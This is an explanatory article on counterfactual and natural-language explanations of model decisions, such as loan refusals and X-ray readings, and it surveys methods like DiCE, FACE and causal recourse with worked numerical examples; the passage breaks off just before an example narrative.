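# Counterfactual and natural-language explanations for people who check or contest AI outputs

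## What explanations are meant to do for the people who supervise AI outputs

A machine-learning model is a trained program that turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a score or a decision. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. A natural-language explanation gives reasons for the output in ordinary sentences. Both belong to explainable AI, the field of research on making the outputs of these models understandable to people. Researchers have proposed both for people with no technical training who need to check an AI system's output or challenge a decision based on it.

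The people who supervise AI outputs have one of two roles. A reviewer sees an output and must accept, correct or reject it, like a radiologist who has to sign the report after her software marks a chest X-ray as showing pneumonia. A decision subject is the person the decision is about, such as a man whose bank turns down his loan application because a model gave it a low score. The radiologist acts before the output takes effect, with the X-ray in front of her. The applicant usually learns of the output afterwards. He knows his own finances better than the bank does, but he can only complain, or change something and apply again.

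### One refusal, three explanations

Suppose the bank has recorded the applicant's income as £30,000 a year. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving him a counterfactual explanation of this form: the bank refused the loan because your income was £30,000, and it would have offered you one if your income had been £45,000.

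A feature attribution explains an output by giving each input variable a number for its contribution. For the same refusal, the values might be −0.42 for income, −0.15 for existing debt and +0.06 for years at current address (invented numbers). A natural-language explanation might be "Your income is low for the sum you want to borrow, and your debts leave little room for repayments." A programmer may have written that sentence as a template with blanks, or a second model may have composed it. A language model's explanation of its own output is called a self-explanation.

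The categories overlap, since the applicant usually receives a counterfactual as a sentence too. They differ in how much they commit the bank to. Anyone with access to the model can test the counterfactual by entering £45,000. The attribution ranks the variables but doesn't give an income at which the refusal would become an approval. The ordinary sentence is the hardest to test, despite being the easiest to read, because it gives no figure for "low".

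Wachter and colleagues give a more exact definition. The model *f* takes the applicant's values *x* for all its variables and returns the score he received, *f*(*x*) = *p*. A counterfactual explanation specifies new values for some of the variables and leaves the rest unchanged, giving an input *x*′ with a different score, *f*(*x*′) = *p*′. Ideally, *x*′ differs from *x* as little as possible. Many such inputs usually exist, and Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several.

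Under this definition, a counterfactual explanation describes only the model. Wachter and colleagues illustrate this with a person who trusts someone because he is a Capricorn. It can be true that she would not trust him if he had another star sign, whether or not astrology is valid. In the same way, the £45,000 sentence can be true of the bank's model even if income has nothing to do with whether this applicant would repay.

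### The aims, and how they pull apart

Wachter and colleagues set out three aims for explanations, all from the decision subject's side. Explanations should help the subject understand why the decision was made, give them grounds to contest it by demanding that the bank revoke or review it, and show them what they could change about their own situation to get a different decision later. Researchers call making such a change recourse.

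The same sentence about income can serve either of the last two aims, depending on the facts. If the applicant really earns £48,000, he can use it to find the faulty record. Without it, he might have to look through everything the bank holds on him, which Wachter and colleagues estimate could run to tens of thousands of items. If he does earn £30,000, a challenge will probably fail and he needs recourse instead. The sentence then gives him a target, but only while the bank keeps using the same model. Raising his salary may also mean changing jobs, and a short time in the new job may count against him. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated condition within a set period. They also wanted lenders to give such explanations even where the law didn't require it.

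Some psychological evidence suggests that counterfactuals suit this forward-looking use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) cites work by Byrne on people who think, after something has gone wrong, about what they could have done to avoid it. For example, a pilot who nearly had an accident thinks that he would not have attempted the landing if he had understood the controller. People who reason like this persist longer and improve at related tasks, while people who dwell on how much worse things could have been do not. This finding is encouraging but indirect, because the pilot came up with a counterfactual about his own action, whereas the loan applicant receives one from a bank about a model he has never seen.

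The reviewer instead wants to tell a right output from a wrong one, an aim older than machine learning. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that used several hundred if-then rules to advise physicians on infections. Their retrospective, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, argues that physicians are morally and legally responsible for acting on a consultant's advice, so they have to understand it well enough to accept that responsibility. Gorry, a researcher at MIT, had already asked in 1973 for programs that set out their steps and facts so that an expert could correct any that were wrong.

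An explanation that serves one of these aims can fail another, and the failures are fairly easy to construct.

An explanation that is useless for recourse can still help someone contest a decision. "If you were ten years younger, the bank would have approved you" gives an applicant nothing to act on, but it may be exactly what he needs to support a complaint of age discrimination. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades, and the counterfactuals for Black students included a change of race to white, which revealed that the predicted score depended on race. They add that a counterfactual that leaves race out does not show that race played no part. A lender that shows applicants only the changes they can make therefore also leaves out evidence they would need for some of the strongest complaints.

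A counterfactual can be true even when the model's output is wrong. Suppose the radiologist is told that the software would have called an X-ray normal without the shadow at the base of the left lung. This is true whether the shadow is pneumonia or an artefact, and it helps her only because she can look at the shadow and judge it herself. A loan officer who reads that £45,000 would have been enough has nothing comparable to look at, and learns very little about whether the refusal was a mistake.

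Using explanations to build trust causes a further conflict. The MYCIN team listed five reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. A persuasive explanation will persuade people of wrong outputs as well as right ones, unless it contains something that reveals the errors. Miller (2017) observes in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that the person giving an explanation may want trust while the person receiving it wants understanding, and that a convincing explanation could then be chosen over a more accurate one.

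### Where the ideas came from

The phrase "closest possible world", common in the literature on counterfactual explanations, comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1973 account explains what makes "if it had been the case that…" sentences true. One of his examples is "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". *Counterfactuals* (2025), a handout for a university metaphysics course, paraphrases his reading of this as the claim that kangaroos topple over in the worlds where they have no tails but which otherwise resemble ours as closely as possible. Lewis allows worlds to tie in how closely they resemble ours, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*. Ties matter in the loan example because two quite different changes may be equally small.

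Philosophers have not settled what makes a possible world close to the actual one. Kment's *Counterfactuals and Explanation* offers counterexamples to Lewis's way of weighing one respect of similarity against another. A similar question arises in lending, where someone has to decide whether £15,000 more income is a smaller change than paying off two credit cards. The answer determines which explanation the applicant gets. Wachter and colleagues use Lewis's idea loosely, altering variables directly without modelling how a change in one would affect the others.

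The second source is research on how people explain things to each other. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences and drew four findings from them. People ask why one thing happened rather than another. They expect an explanation to give one or two causes, selected from very many. They find references to causes more satisfying than probabilities. When they explain something, they fit the explanation to what they think the listener already believes.

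The "rather than" finding has had the most influence. Miller adopts the terms "fact" for what happened and "foil" for what the questioner had in mind instead. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "she was hot" works as an answer when the foil is leaving the door shut, but not when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action.

Miller warns against confusing a foil with a counterfactual. The foil is a different outcome, whereas the counterfactual in a counterfactual explanation is a different input. The distinction is hard to see when a loan is refused, because approval is the only alternative, but it becomes clear when there are several possible outputs. A physician who asks why the software suggests pneumonia may want to know why it didn't suggest heart failure, or why it suggested anything at all, and the two questions need different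 answers. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) makes the general point that explaining a predicted class requires a contrast with another class, and that choosing that class is not trivial.

Not everyone accepts that explanation is always contrastive. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher Ruben, who doubts it and thinks traditional theories of explanation can handle whatever contrast there is. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, hold that some why-questions have no hidden foil. On their account, people ask these plain questions out of curiosity and ask contrastive ones when something surprises them. The dispute may not matter much here, because an applicant who expected approval and a radiologist who disagrees with her software have both been surprised.

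Miller's evidence is about people talking to people, though, so whether it applies to software has to be tested separately. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, with 628 participants who chose suitable exercises for people described to them. Some participants saw only reasons for the AI's choice. Others saw how its choice differed from the one that a separate model predicted a person would make. The second group became significantly better at doing the task by themselves, and the decisions they made with the AI's help were no less accurate. The study measured only short-term learning, and none of the aims above covers this benefit, since getting better at choosing exercises is different from spotting when the AI has chosen badly.

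The third source is the expert systems of the 1970s, particularly MYCIN. Its explanations began as a debugging command that printed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team realised that an English version would help physicians. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the system that grew out of this. Each building block of a rule had a template with blanks, so the program could turn any rule into English. Under one rule, if an organism is gram-negative and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. When the program asked a question, a physician could type WHY to see which rule required the answer. Typing HOW showed which rules had led to a conclusion.

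Such a rule resembles a counterfactual but is not one, because it gives conditions that favour the conclusion without guaranteeing that removing one of them would have changed it. As Wachter and colleagues note, an organism with another stain or shape might still be identified as *Neisseria*.

### Terms for judging an explanation

MYCIN's printed rules were translations of the program's actual mechanism. This made its explanations faithful almost automatically, an advantage that later systems lost. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually determined the model's output. A neural network has no such rules to print; even the toy network behind the law-school example had 941 numerical weights. Someone has to produce the explanation separately, and it can then be false. Miller makes a related distinction between an explanation and a justification, which shows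 why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. A fluent paragraph from a language model could be an explanation or a justification in this sense.

An explanation can be faithful without being useful. The MYCIN team found that the system's rules lacked "support knowledge", the medical reasons why a rule's conclusion follows from its conditions, and that this severely limited their use for teaching.

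Simulatability is how well a person given the explanation can predict what the model does on other inputs. It can be poor even when the explanation is entirely faithful. Our applicant learned that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, and may predict that a colleague who earns £45,000 would be approved. If the colleague has larger debts, that prediction may well be wrong, because the counterfactual held the applicant's debts fixed.

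The usual measure of failure for reviewers is overreliance, which means accepting a wrong AI output. Underreliance, which means rejecting a correct one, must also be measured, because a radiologist who always overrules her software never overrelies on it but rejects all its correct outputs. According to Buçinca and colleagues, studies across varied tasks and styles of explanation have found overreliance when people see an AI recommendation with reasons for it.

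The last term, domain, means a kind of data together with the decision made from it and the people who use the result. In one domain, a bank scores loan applications and applicants hear the result; in another, radiologists read chest X-rays. Wachter and colleagues already saw difficulties in moving explanation methods between domains. In an image, the smallest change that alters a classifier's output is often invisible, so the closest counterfactual X-ray might look identical to the original and explain nothing to the radiologist. An earlier method for documents worked by deleting words, which has no obvious equivalent for a number such as income.

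The first question to check against the evidence is whether people use these explanations well. Reviewers who have them should reject more of the wrong outputs without also rejecting more of the right ones, and decision subjects should find real grounds for a challenge or a change that gets them the loan. The second is whether an explanation that works in one domain also works in another, where the data, the decision and the people may all differ.

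## Computing a counterfactual explanation for a decision made from tabular data

Tabular data come in rows and columns, with one row per applicant and one column per variable. To compute a counterfactual for an applicant it has refused, the bank leaves its trained model alone and searches for an altered input *x*′ that gives the output he wanted. Wachter and colleagues set up the search as a minimisation over *x*′ of

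λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

where *y*′ is the target output and *d* is the distance between *x*′ and the applicant's real data *x*. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises change. The positive number λ sets the balance between them. The bank starts with a small λ, finds the best *x*′, raises λ and searches again, until *f*(*x*′) is close enough to *y*′.

### A loan with two variables

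The calculation can be done by hand with a simpler model than the one in the £45,000 example. The bank approves a loan if 0.04·income − 0.03·debt − 1.08 is at least 0, with both amounts in £1,000s. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 12 scores −0.24, so the bank refuses him. It would have approved the loan if his income had been 36 or his debt had been 4, because either change alone would have raised his score to exactly 0.

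Which of the two he hears about depends on *d*. If *d* simply adds up the changes, income wins, because 6 is less than 8. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by that variable's median absolute deviation (MAD) first:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

To get the MAD for income, the bank takes the median income in its data, works out how far each customer's income is from it, and takes the median of those differences. Suppose the MAD is 5 for income and 20 for debt. Dividing each change by its MAD gives 6/5 = 1.2 for income and 8/20 = 0.4 for debt, so the bank now tells the applicant that a debt of £4,000 would have been enough. The income and debt explanations are both true of the same model, and which one the applicant gets depends on the choice of distance.

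For a linear model like this one, the weighted search always changes the variable with the largest product of coefficient and MAD, as long as that variable can move far enough. The product is 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 for debt and 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 for income, so the search changes debt. If the MAD of debt were below about 6.7, it would change income instead. The explanation the applicant receives therefore depends on how much other customers' debts vary. Under this weighting, a change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. That is reasonable as statistics, but people can differ widely in something that none of them can easily change.

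The same example shows why λ has to rise. With λ = 10 and the weighted distance, the best *x*′ has a debt of about £6,800 and a score of −0.08, which is still a refusal. With λ = 100 the debt is about £4,300, and with λ = 1,000 it is about £4,030. The score approaches 0 without reaching it, so a bank would be wrong to tell the applicant that a debt of £4,030 is low enough. The bank has to aim slightly past the threshold or check the rounded figure against the model.

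With a neural network, the search can get stuck at a local minimum, an input that scores better than all nearby inputs but is not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore start the search from several random points and keep the best result. They use ADAM, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, and report that any optimiser able to train the model seems to work equally well.

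They prefer absolute changes to squared ones because squaring favours many small changes over one large one. With unweighted squared changes, the loan applicant would hear that he needed an income of £33,840 and a debt of £9,120, which is harder to take in than one figure.

### Five law students

In the law-school example, the network predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and entrance exam score. Wachter and colleagues scaled its output so that 0 was the average, then looked for changes to five students' data that would give each a predicted score of 0. They first measured the size of these changes with plain squared distance.

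The dataset codes race as 0 for white and 1 for Black, but the search treated it as an ordinary number and returned values such as 0.3, −0.4 and −1.0. Capping the values between 0 and 1 would have removed the negative ones but left the fractions. The solution was to run the search twice for each student, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and keep the counterfactual closer to the student's original data.

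That fixed the race values but led to GPAs outside the valid range. Since race could no longer absorb part of the change, the search moved GPA to 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. GPA covers a range of a few points and the exam a range of dozens, so a distance that counts a point of each equally treats even an extreme change in GPA as small. Dividing changes by each variable's spread fixed this. When absolute changes were divided by the MAD, GPA didn't change at all.

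| Distance | Race | White student (GPA 2.7, exam 18.3) | Black student (GPA 3.3, exam 28.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Any number | GPA 2.9, exam 18.4, race −1.0 | GPA 3.5, exam 28.1, race −0.3 |
| Squared | 0 or 1 | GPA 8.4, exam 20.6, white | GPA 5.3, exam 28.9, white |
| Squared, over standard deviation | 0 or 1 | GPA 2.9, exam 34.1, white | GPA 3.4, exam 33.4, white |
| Absolute, over MAD | 0 or 1 | GPA 2.7, exam 34.9, white | GPA 3.3, exam 33.5, white |

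All four rows come from the same network. The repairs also depended on people recognizing that 8.4 isn't a possible GPA. In less familiar columns, people might not notice a wrong value.

### Several answers instead of one

A single counterfactual may involve changing a fact that is correct and that the applicant can't change, even when a different change would also lead to approval. Wachter and colleagues suggested giving the applicant a set of counterfactuals from different local minima, but searches from several random starting points can produce nearly identical counterfactuals.

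DiCE, a method that Mothilal, Sharma and Tan published in 2020 in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, looks for *k* counterfactuals *c*₁ to *c*ₖ together and rewards them for being unlike each other. It minimises

(1/*k*) Σᵢ loss(*f*(*c*ᵢ), *y*′) + (λ₁/*k*) Σᵢ *d*(*c*ᵢ, *x*) − λ₂ det(*K*)

The first two terms average the two terms of Wachter and colleagues' objective over the answers, with a different loss. *K* is a table of similarities with entries 1/(1 + *d*(*c*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ)). Its determinant is near 1 when all the answers are far apart and near 0 when two of them are almost the same. For two answers, the determinant equals 1 minus the square of their similarity. In the loan example, "income of £36,000" and "debt of £4,000" are 1.6 apart by the weighted distance, which gives a determinant of 0.85. "Debt of £4,000" and "debt of £3,000" are 0.05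 apart, which gives 0.09.

There is a trade-off between offering diverse counterfactuals and changing few variables in each. In *CounterFlowNet*, Furman, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of DiCE on a public dataset of German loan applicants. One scored 88% for leaving variables unchanged but only 15% for diversity. The other scored 43% for leaving variables unchanged and 38% for diversity, but only 63% of its answers changed the model's decision, as a counterfactual explanation must.

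A longer list of counterfactuals gives the applicant more options, but the bank can also be more selective about which ones it shows him.

### Inputs that could occur

The GPA of 8.4 broke a rule about one variable. An input is harder to catch when every value is normal but the combination isn't, such as a 19-year-old with twenty years at the same employer. To be plausible, the whole row must look as if it came from the same population as the data.

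FACE, by Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2020), ensures this by using only real rows. It links each past applicant to similar ones and gives each link a weight, which is higher when the two are further apart or when there is less data between them. A shortest-path search then runs from the refused applicant to someone whom the model approves with enough confidence and who has many similar neighbours. The result is a real person's data, reached in small steps through regions where data is plentiful. Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, object that choosing only from existing rows limits the variety of answers, that the results may be unstable depending on the size of the dataset, and that the search takes a lot of computation.

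Generative models try to keep the realism and drop the restriction. They learn what the data look like and then produce new rows. CounterFlowNet builds a counterfactual in steps, each time picking a variable, picking a new value for it, or stopping. Furman and colleagues train it so that the probability of producing *x*′ is proportional to a reward:

*R* = *R*_validity^λ₁ · *R*_closeness^λ₂ · *R*_plausibility^λ₃ · *R*_sparsity^λ₄

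The exponents, each between 0 and 1, set how much each factor counts. The sparsity factor is 1 for one changed variable, about 0.37 for two and about 0.14 for three. The plausibility factor falls when the data around *x*′ are much sparser than the data around its neighbours. Because the factors are multiplied, a zero on any of them rules out the answer. However, the validity factor is deliberately gradual, so an input that the model would still refuse by a small margin receives a moderate reward. Furman and colleagues therefore have to filter out such failures at the end.

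CounterFlowNet also sorts numbers into bins and reports the middle of the bin. If incomes ran from £0 to £128,000 in 64 bins, the applicant who needed £36,000 would be told £37,000.

Zhang and colleagues use a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing a little of the noise at a time. At every step they push the emerging row in the direction

∇log *p*(*y*′ | *x̂*) / ‖∇log *p*(*y*′ | *x̂*)‖ − ∇*d*(*x*, *x̂*) / ‖∇*d*(*x*, *x̂*)‖

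where *x̂* is the current guess at the noise-free row. The first part points towards approval and the second points back towards the applicant's own data. This needs a model with gradients, and it needs variables that can change by small amounts. A variable such as type of employment can't, and trying every combination is hopeless, since ten such variables with five options each give almost ten million. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace each category with a set of positive weights that add up to 1. They can adjust these weights gradually, and they pick the category with the largest weight at the end.

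*DiCoFlex* (Furman, Marszalek and colleagues, 2025) trains a generative model on real rows. For each applicant, it finds the nearest people whom the bank's model puts in the other class, and the generative model learns to produce rows like theirs. It can then return many counterfactuals at once without running the bank's model again, so the procedure doesn't guarantee that each one would change the decision.

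The comparison in *CounterFlowNet* suggests that more realistic counterfactuals can require larger changes. A version of DiCE that looks up stored rows beat CounterFlowNet on the plausibility measure on each of five datasets with numerical variables. On the Adult census data, where the task is to predict income, DiCE scored 0.17 against CounterFlowNet's 0.20, with lower being better, but its changes to numerical variables were more than twice as large, at 0.44 against 0.19. DiCoFlex gave the most varied counterfactuals on that dataset, but altered nearly every numerical variable to do so. These figures come from the developers of two of the methods, and none of them measures whether an applicant would find the counterfactuals believable.

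### Changes the person could make

A plausible row may still describe changes the person can't make. Many 25-year-olds get loans, for example, but a 40-year-old applicant can't become 25. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) therefore limits the search to a set of permitted changes *A*(*x*), and looks for the easiest change *a* in that set such that the model approves *x* + *a*. The set can hold a variable fixed, as with country of birth, or let it move only one way, as with age.

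For linear models, they solve this by integer programming, which can also prove that no permitted change works. Suppose the loan applicant can earn at most £2,000 more and pay off at most £3,000. His best possible score is −0.24 + 0.08 + 0.09 = −0.07, so the bank would still refuse him, but he is better off knowing this than working towards a target he can't reach. Amgoud and Cooper (2026) make the general point in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* that a method restricted to actionable changes may have no explanation to return.

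The later methods differ in how strictly they enforce the list. CounterFlowNet rules out forbidden changes by setting their probability to zero. DiCoFlex only gives them more weight in the distance used to choose training examples, and Furman and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prevent them completely. On the German loan data, the two versions of DiCE satisfied the rules on individual variables 91% and 57% of the time.

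Constraints also make counterfactuals more distant from the original input. On the Adult data, CounterFlowNet's numerical changes averaged 0.22 without constraints and 0.28 when sex, race, native country and marital status were fixed and age and education could only rise. At least 97% of the counterfactuals still changed the decision.

### When one change causes another

Every method so far edits some cells in a row as if the others would stay the same. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that when a person changes one thing, others change as a result. They describe these effects with structural equations, each of which gives one variable as a function of its causes plus a remainder specific to the person. They then look for the easiest action that would lead to approval, instead of the nearest approved row.

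Suppose people in the loan example borrow more as they earn more, so that debt = 0.5·income + *u*, with amounts in thousands of pounds. The computation first uses the applicant's debt of 12 and income of 30 to find *u*, the part of his debt that doesn't depend on income, which is −3. It then changes his income and recalculates his debt. At an income of 36, his debt rises to 15 and his score is −0.09, so he would be refused again even if he raised his income exactly as the earlier counterfactual described. He would need an income of £39,600. If two-thirds of every extra pound went towards paying off debt instead, £34,000 would be enough. Reducing his debt to £4,000 would get him the loan in either case, because debt has no effect on income in these equations.

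Wachter and colleagues defended leaving out causal links between variables. They argued that treating variables as independent is right for finding an error in a record, because a clerk who mistypes an income doesn't change the recorded debt. They also doubted that a company could build an accurate causal model and explain it to the public. In their second example, a model predicted diabetes risk from variables including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, and they thought the links among those three alone were extremely hard to capture.

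The defence seems sound for contesting a decision but weak for recourse. In their own diabetes example, one woman's risk score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. She cannot set her insulin level directly, and whatever she did to change it would probably change other measurements too. The causal alternative, however, depends on accurate equations. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, note that causal models are often unknown in practice, so someone must estimate them from data or write them down with experts' help. In the loan example, a wrong guess about how people use extra income moves the target from £34,000 to £39,600.

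### The critique of hidden assumptions

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that problems of this kind affect the whole approach. They group counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" that US credit law requires lenders to give for a refusal, since both pick out a few variables and leave out the rest. They argue that the usefulness of such explanations, which look objective, depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

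One assumption is that a change in a variable corresponds to something a person can do. Karimi and colleagues address this most directly, but their approach requires a causal model. Another assumption is that the training data alone can put variables on a common scale, as when scaling by the median absolute deviation (MAD) makes £20,000 of debt equivalent to £5,000 of income. Wachter and colleagues called the MAD only a sensible first choice, to be refined for the subject and the task, which concedes that the data alone are not enough. Someone still has to do the refining, and the formula leaves out the applicant's own view of what is hard for him. Offering several diverse counterfactuals lets him apply that view himself, but only to the ones he sees.

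Barocas and colleagues also question the assumption that the variables matter only for this decision. An applicant who empties his savings to cut his debt to £4,000 may qualify for the loan and then be unable to pay for a broken boiler. None of the methods above accounts for such effects on the rest of a person's life.

Three further assumptions concern the model. The first is that it stays the same until the applicant reapplies. A lender's promise to honour the stated condition would protect him if the model changed, and so might a stricter search that Artelt and colleagues describe, which accepts *x*′ only if every plausible revision of the model would approve it too. The second is that the model is monotonic, meaning that an improvement in a feature such as income never turns an approval into a refusal. The search has tested only £36,000, so "£36,000 would have been enough" doesn't guarantee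 approval at higher incomes, and a model for a product aimed at modest earners might refuse someone on £45,000. The third is that there are only two outcomes. A lender that sets interest rates by score could approve the applicant at £36,000 on terms he wouldn't accept.

Addressing these assumptions creates new difficulties. To recommend changes that suit the applicant's life, the bank would have to learn much more about that life, or decide on his behalf what is good for him. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox here, because the explanation was meant partly to respect his autonomy. Leaving the choice of variables to the bank gives it unchecked power. And the more useful the explanations become, the more of the model they reveal. The loan example is an extreme case, because the bank's entire decision rule is a straight line and the two counterfactuals, an income of 36 with a debt of 12 and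 an income of 30 with a debt of 4, are enough to determine it.

The critique applies mostly to recourse. An applicant who only wants to check whether the bank has his income right can do so even if the £36,000 doesn't correspond to any action he could take. But the bank has to mention income, and whether it does depends on the distance measure.

### What such a statement guarantees

Amgoud and Cooper list nine properties, or axioms, that one might want from any method for producing counterfactuals. They prove that seven combinations of these axioms are impossible for any method to satisfy, and that every other combination is achievable unless it contradicts the logical links between the axioms.

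Success, Novelty and Strong Validity are one combination of properties that no method can satisfy. Success means the method always returns at least one answer. Novelty means an answer contains only values the person doesn't already have. Strong Validity means everyone with the values in an answer gets a different decision from that person, whatever else is true of them. Suppose a lender approves people who have a job or a pension, but not both. For an applicant with neither, "a job" isn't strongly valid, because someone with a job and a pension is refused. "A pension" and "a job and a pension" fail for the same reason. A method that satisfies Novelty and Strong Validity therefore can't return an answer for this applicant, which violates Success.

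Weak Validity requires only that the decision would change for this applicant with everything else about him held fixed. It is always compatible with Success and Novelty. Amgoud and Cooper prove that every method that returns the nearest input with a different output belongs to this weaker family. They place DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues in it.

"An income of £36,000" is weakly valid for the loan applicant, who owes £12,000. A strongly valid answer would be an income that leads to approval at any level of debt, which is £102,000 if debts in the bank's data go up to £100,000. The larger figure is of little use to the applicant, though he could safely pass it on to a colleague.

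The axioms separate five types of counterfactual, three of which Amgoud and Cooper say are new. Two of the five are necessary reasons, which take the form "if it had not been the case that…". A necessary reason names facts whose replacement by any other values would change the decision. Amgoud and Cooper think these suit people better when they exist, since one short statement covers all the alternatives. They base this on earlier research about people's preference for short explanations and ran no experiment themselves. Such reasons will seldom exist in lending, because changing a refused applicant's income from £30,000 to £29,000, for example, would not make the bank accept. The theory fits categories better than amounts of money, and it assumes that every variable has a finite number of possible values.

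### How hard it is to find the smallest change

By definition, a counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the data that would change the decision. Whether a computer can find that change in reasonable time depends on the model. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP-hard problems have no such algorithm unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

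Artelt and colleagues collected the known results on how hard it is to find the smallest change. The problem is tractable for a single decision tree and for a linear model with two outputs, such as the one in the loan example. It is NP-hard for ordinary neural networks and for models that combine many trees, which lenders might well prefer for their accuracy. Adding requirements can make an easy case hard. For a linear model, finding the smallest change becomes intractable in the worst case if the answer must also pass a plausibility test that is itself a neural network.

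Artelt and colleagues prove that settling for an answer that is nearly the smallest doesn't help in general. They use a version of Wachter and colleagues' objective in which λ multiplies the distance instead of the miss. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value within a factor of 2^*p*(*n*) of the best possible, where *n* is the size of the model and *p* is any polynomial. This holds for networks with a single hidden layer, for averages of decision trees and for nearest-neighbour models, which classify a case by the most similar stored ones. The proofs show that an algorithm with this guarantee could also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. 3-SAT is the hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions.

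The theorems cover yes-or-no inputs and leave open what happens with continuous ones such as income. They also concern the worst case, so a search may do well on most applicants and on most models that banks use. The quantity that is hard to approximate combines the size of the change with how far the result misses the target, so an algorithm can fail by not reaching the target at all. Artelt and colleagues found no complexity results for causal counterfactuals and call that gap alarming because real uses depend so much on causes. They advise accepting a counterfactual with reasonable properties rather than insisting on the best one.

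For models written as logical formulas over yes-or-no variables, Amgoud and Cooper show that checking whether a given change alters the decision takes time proportional to the number of variables. Checking whether it is also the smallest such change is co-NP-complete, so again nobody expects a fast general method. A bank can therefore run its model once and tell an applicant that a given change would have been enough, but for many kinds of model it has no efficient general way to confirm that no smaller change would have been enough.

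## Producing an explanation in words

A counterfactual search produces a row of numbers, so a programmer or a language model must then write the sentence that the applicant reads. The writer can truthfully report only the available information, which varies a great deal between methods.

The applicant from the previous section earns £30,000 and owes £12,000. The bank refused him but would have approved him if he had either earned £36,000 or owed £4,000.

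### Templates

*Towards Feasible Counterfactual Explanations* (Salimi, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) turns counterfactuals from DiCE into written advice. A person first sorts the variables into four categories, each with its own sentence pattern. The last two examples below assume a lender that also uses length of credit history and age.

| Can the applicant change it? | Filled template |
|---|---|
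| Yes, directly | Reduce debt from £12,000 to £4,000 |
| Yes, by changing something else | Take steps to increase income from £30,000 to £36,000 |
| No, and it isn't sensitive | Having a value of 10 for years of credit history would provide a better chance of approval compared to a value of 4 |
| No, and it is sensitive | Your age has contributed to the rejection |

The figures in the first two rows come from the counterfactuals, and the bank can check each one by running its model. But whoever sorted the variables judged that the applicant can act on them. Salimi and colleagues thought people could directly change only 9 of the 131 variables in the six datasets used to develop the categories.

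Explanations that use the last two patterns can go beyond what the computation supports. DiCE may change several variables at once, and the result then shows only that the whole set is enough to change the decision. Suppose it lowers both an applicant's debt and his age. The advice in the text is to reduce the debt, with age mentioned only as a contributing factor. He could follow this advice and be refused again, because the model never approved him at his real age. The problem may be common in lending, since Salimi and colleagues classed 8 of the 11 variables in their credit test data as ones the applicant can't change.

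The patterns are based on advice that 33 undergraduates wrote for rejected loan applicants. Each student saw counterfactuals with four or five changes, either as a table and a chart or as simple text. Of 108 responses, 39 gave the new values without the current ones, 23 left out the amounts, and 20 left out some of the changes. Text from a template is stiffer than a person's advice, but it doesn't omit numbers.

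In a second study, 54 people rated either the templates or a baseline that treated every variable as changeable, with suggestions that included changing one's parents' level of education. The templates scored significantly higher for feasibility in health, education and finance, and for acceptability in health and education. Differences in articulation and sensitivity were not significant, although the abstract suggests otherwise. The baseline was easy to beat, and each group had about nine people per subject area. Salimi and colleagues also report using a test for paired ratings, even though different people rated the two versions. One participant pointed out that changing from owning a home to renting would mean selling the house. The categories describe kinds of variable, so they can't account for such circumstances.

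The wording of an explanation can add a claim to it. "A debt of £4,000 would have been enough" describes a past decision, whereas "Reduce debt to £4,000" sounds like a promise about the next one. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of an applicant told to raise her account balance to $14,000. She may also assume that any higher balance would do, but if the model is not monotonic, it could reject her at some higher balances.

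### Language models that narrate numbers

In the second method, a language model turns the output of an explanation algorithm into prose. The input is usually a table of SHAP values. SHAP, the most widely used feature attribution method, averages a variable's contribution to the output being explained over all possible combinations of the other variables. For a linear model with independent variables, the SHAP value is the variable's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average value.

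Suppose the bank's customers earn £50,000 and owe £30,000 on average. The bank's formula, 0.04·income − 0.03·debt − 1.08 with amounts in thousands, then gives an average score of 0.02. The applicant's income contributes 0.04 × (30 − 50) = −0.80 and his debt −0.03 × (12 − 30) = +0.54. Together with the average score, these add up to his own score of −0.24. A language model might write (an invented example):

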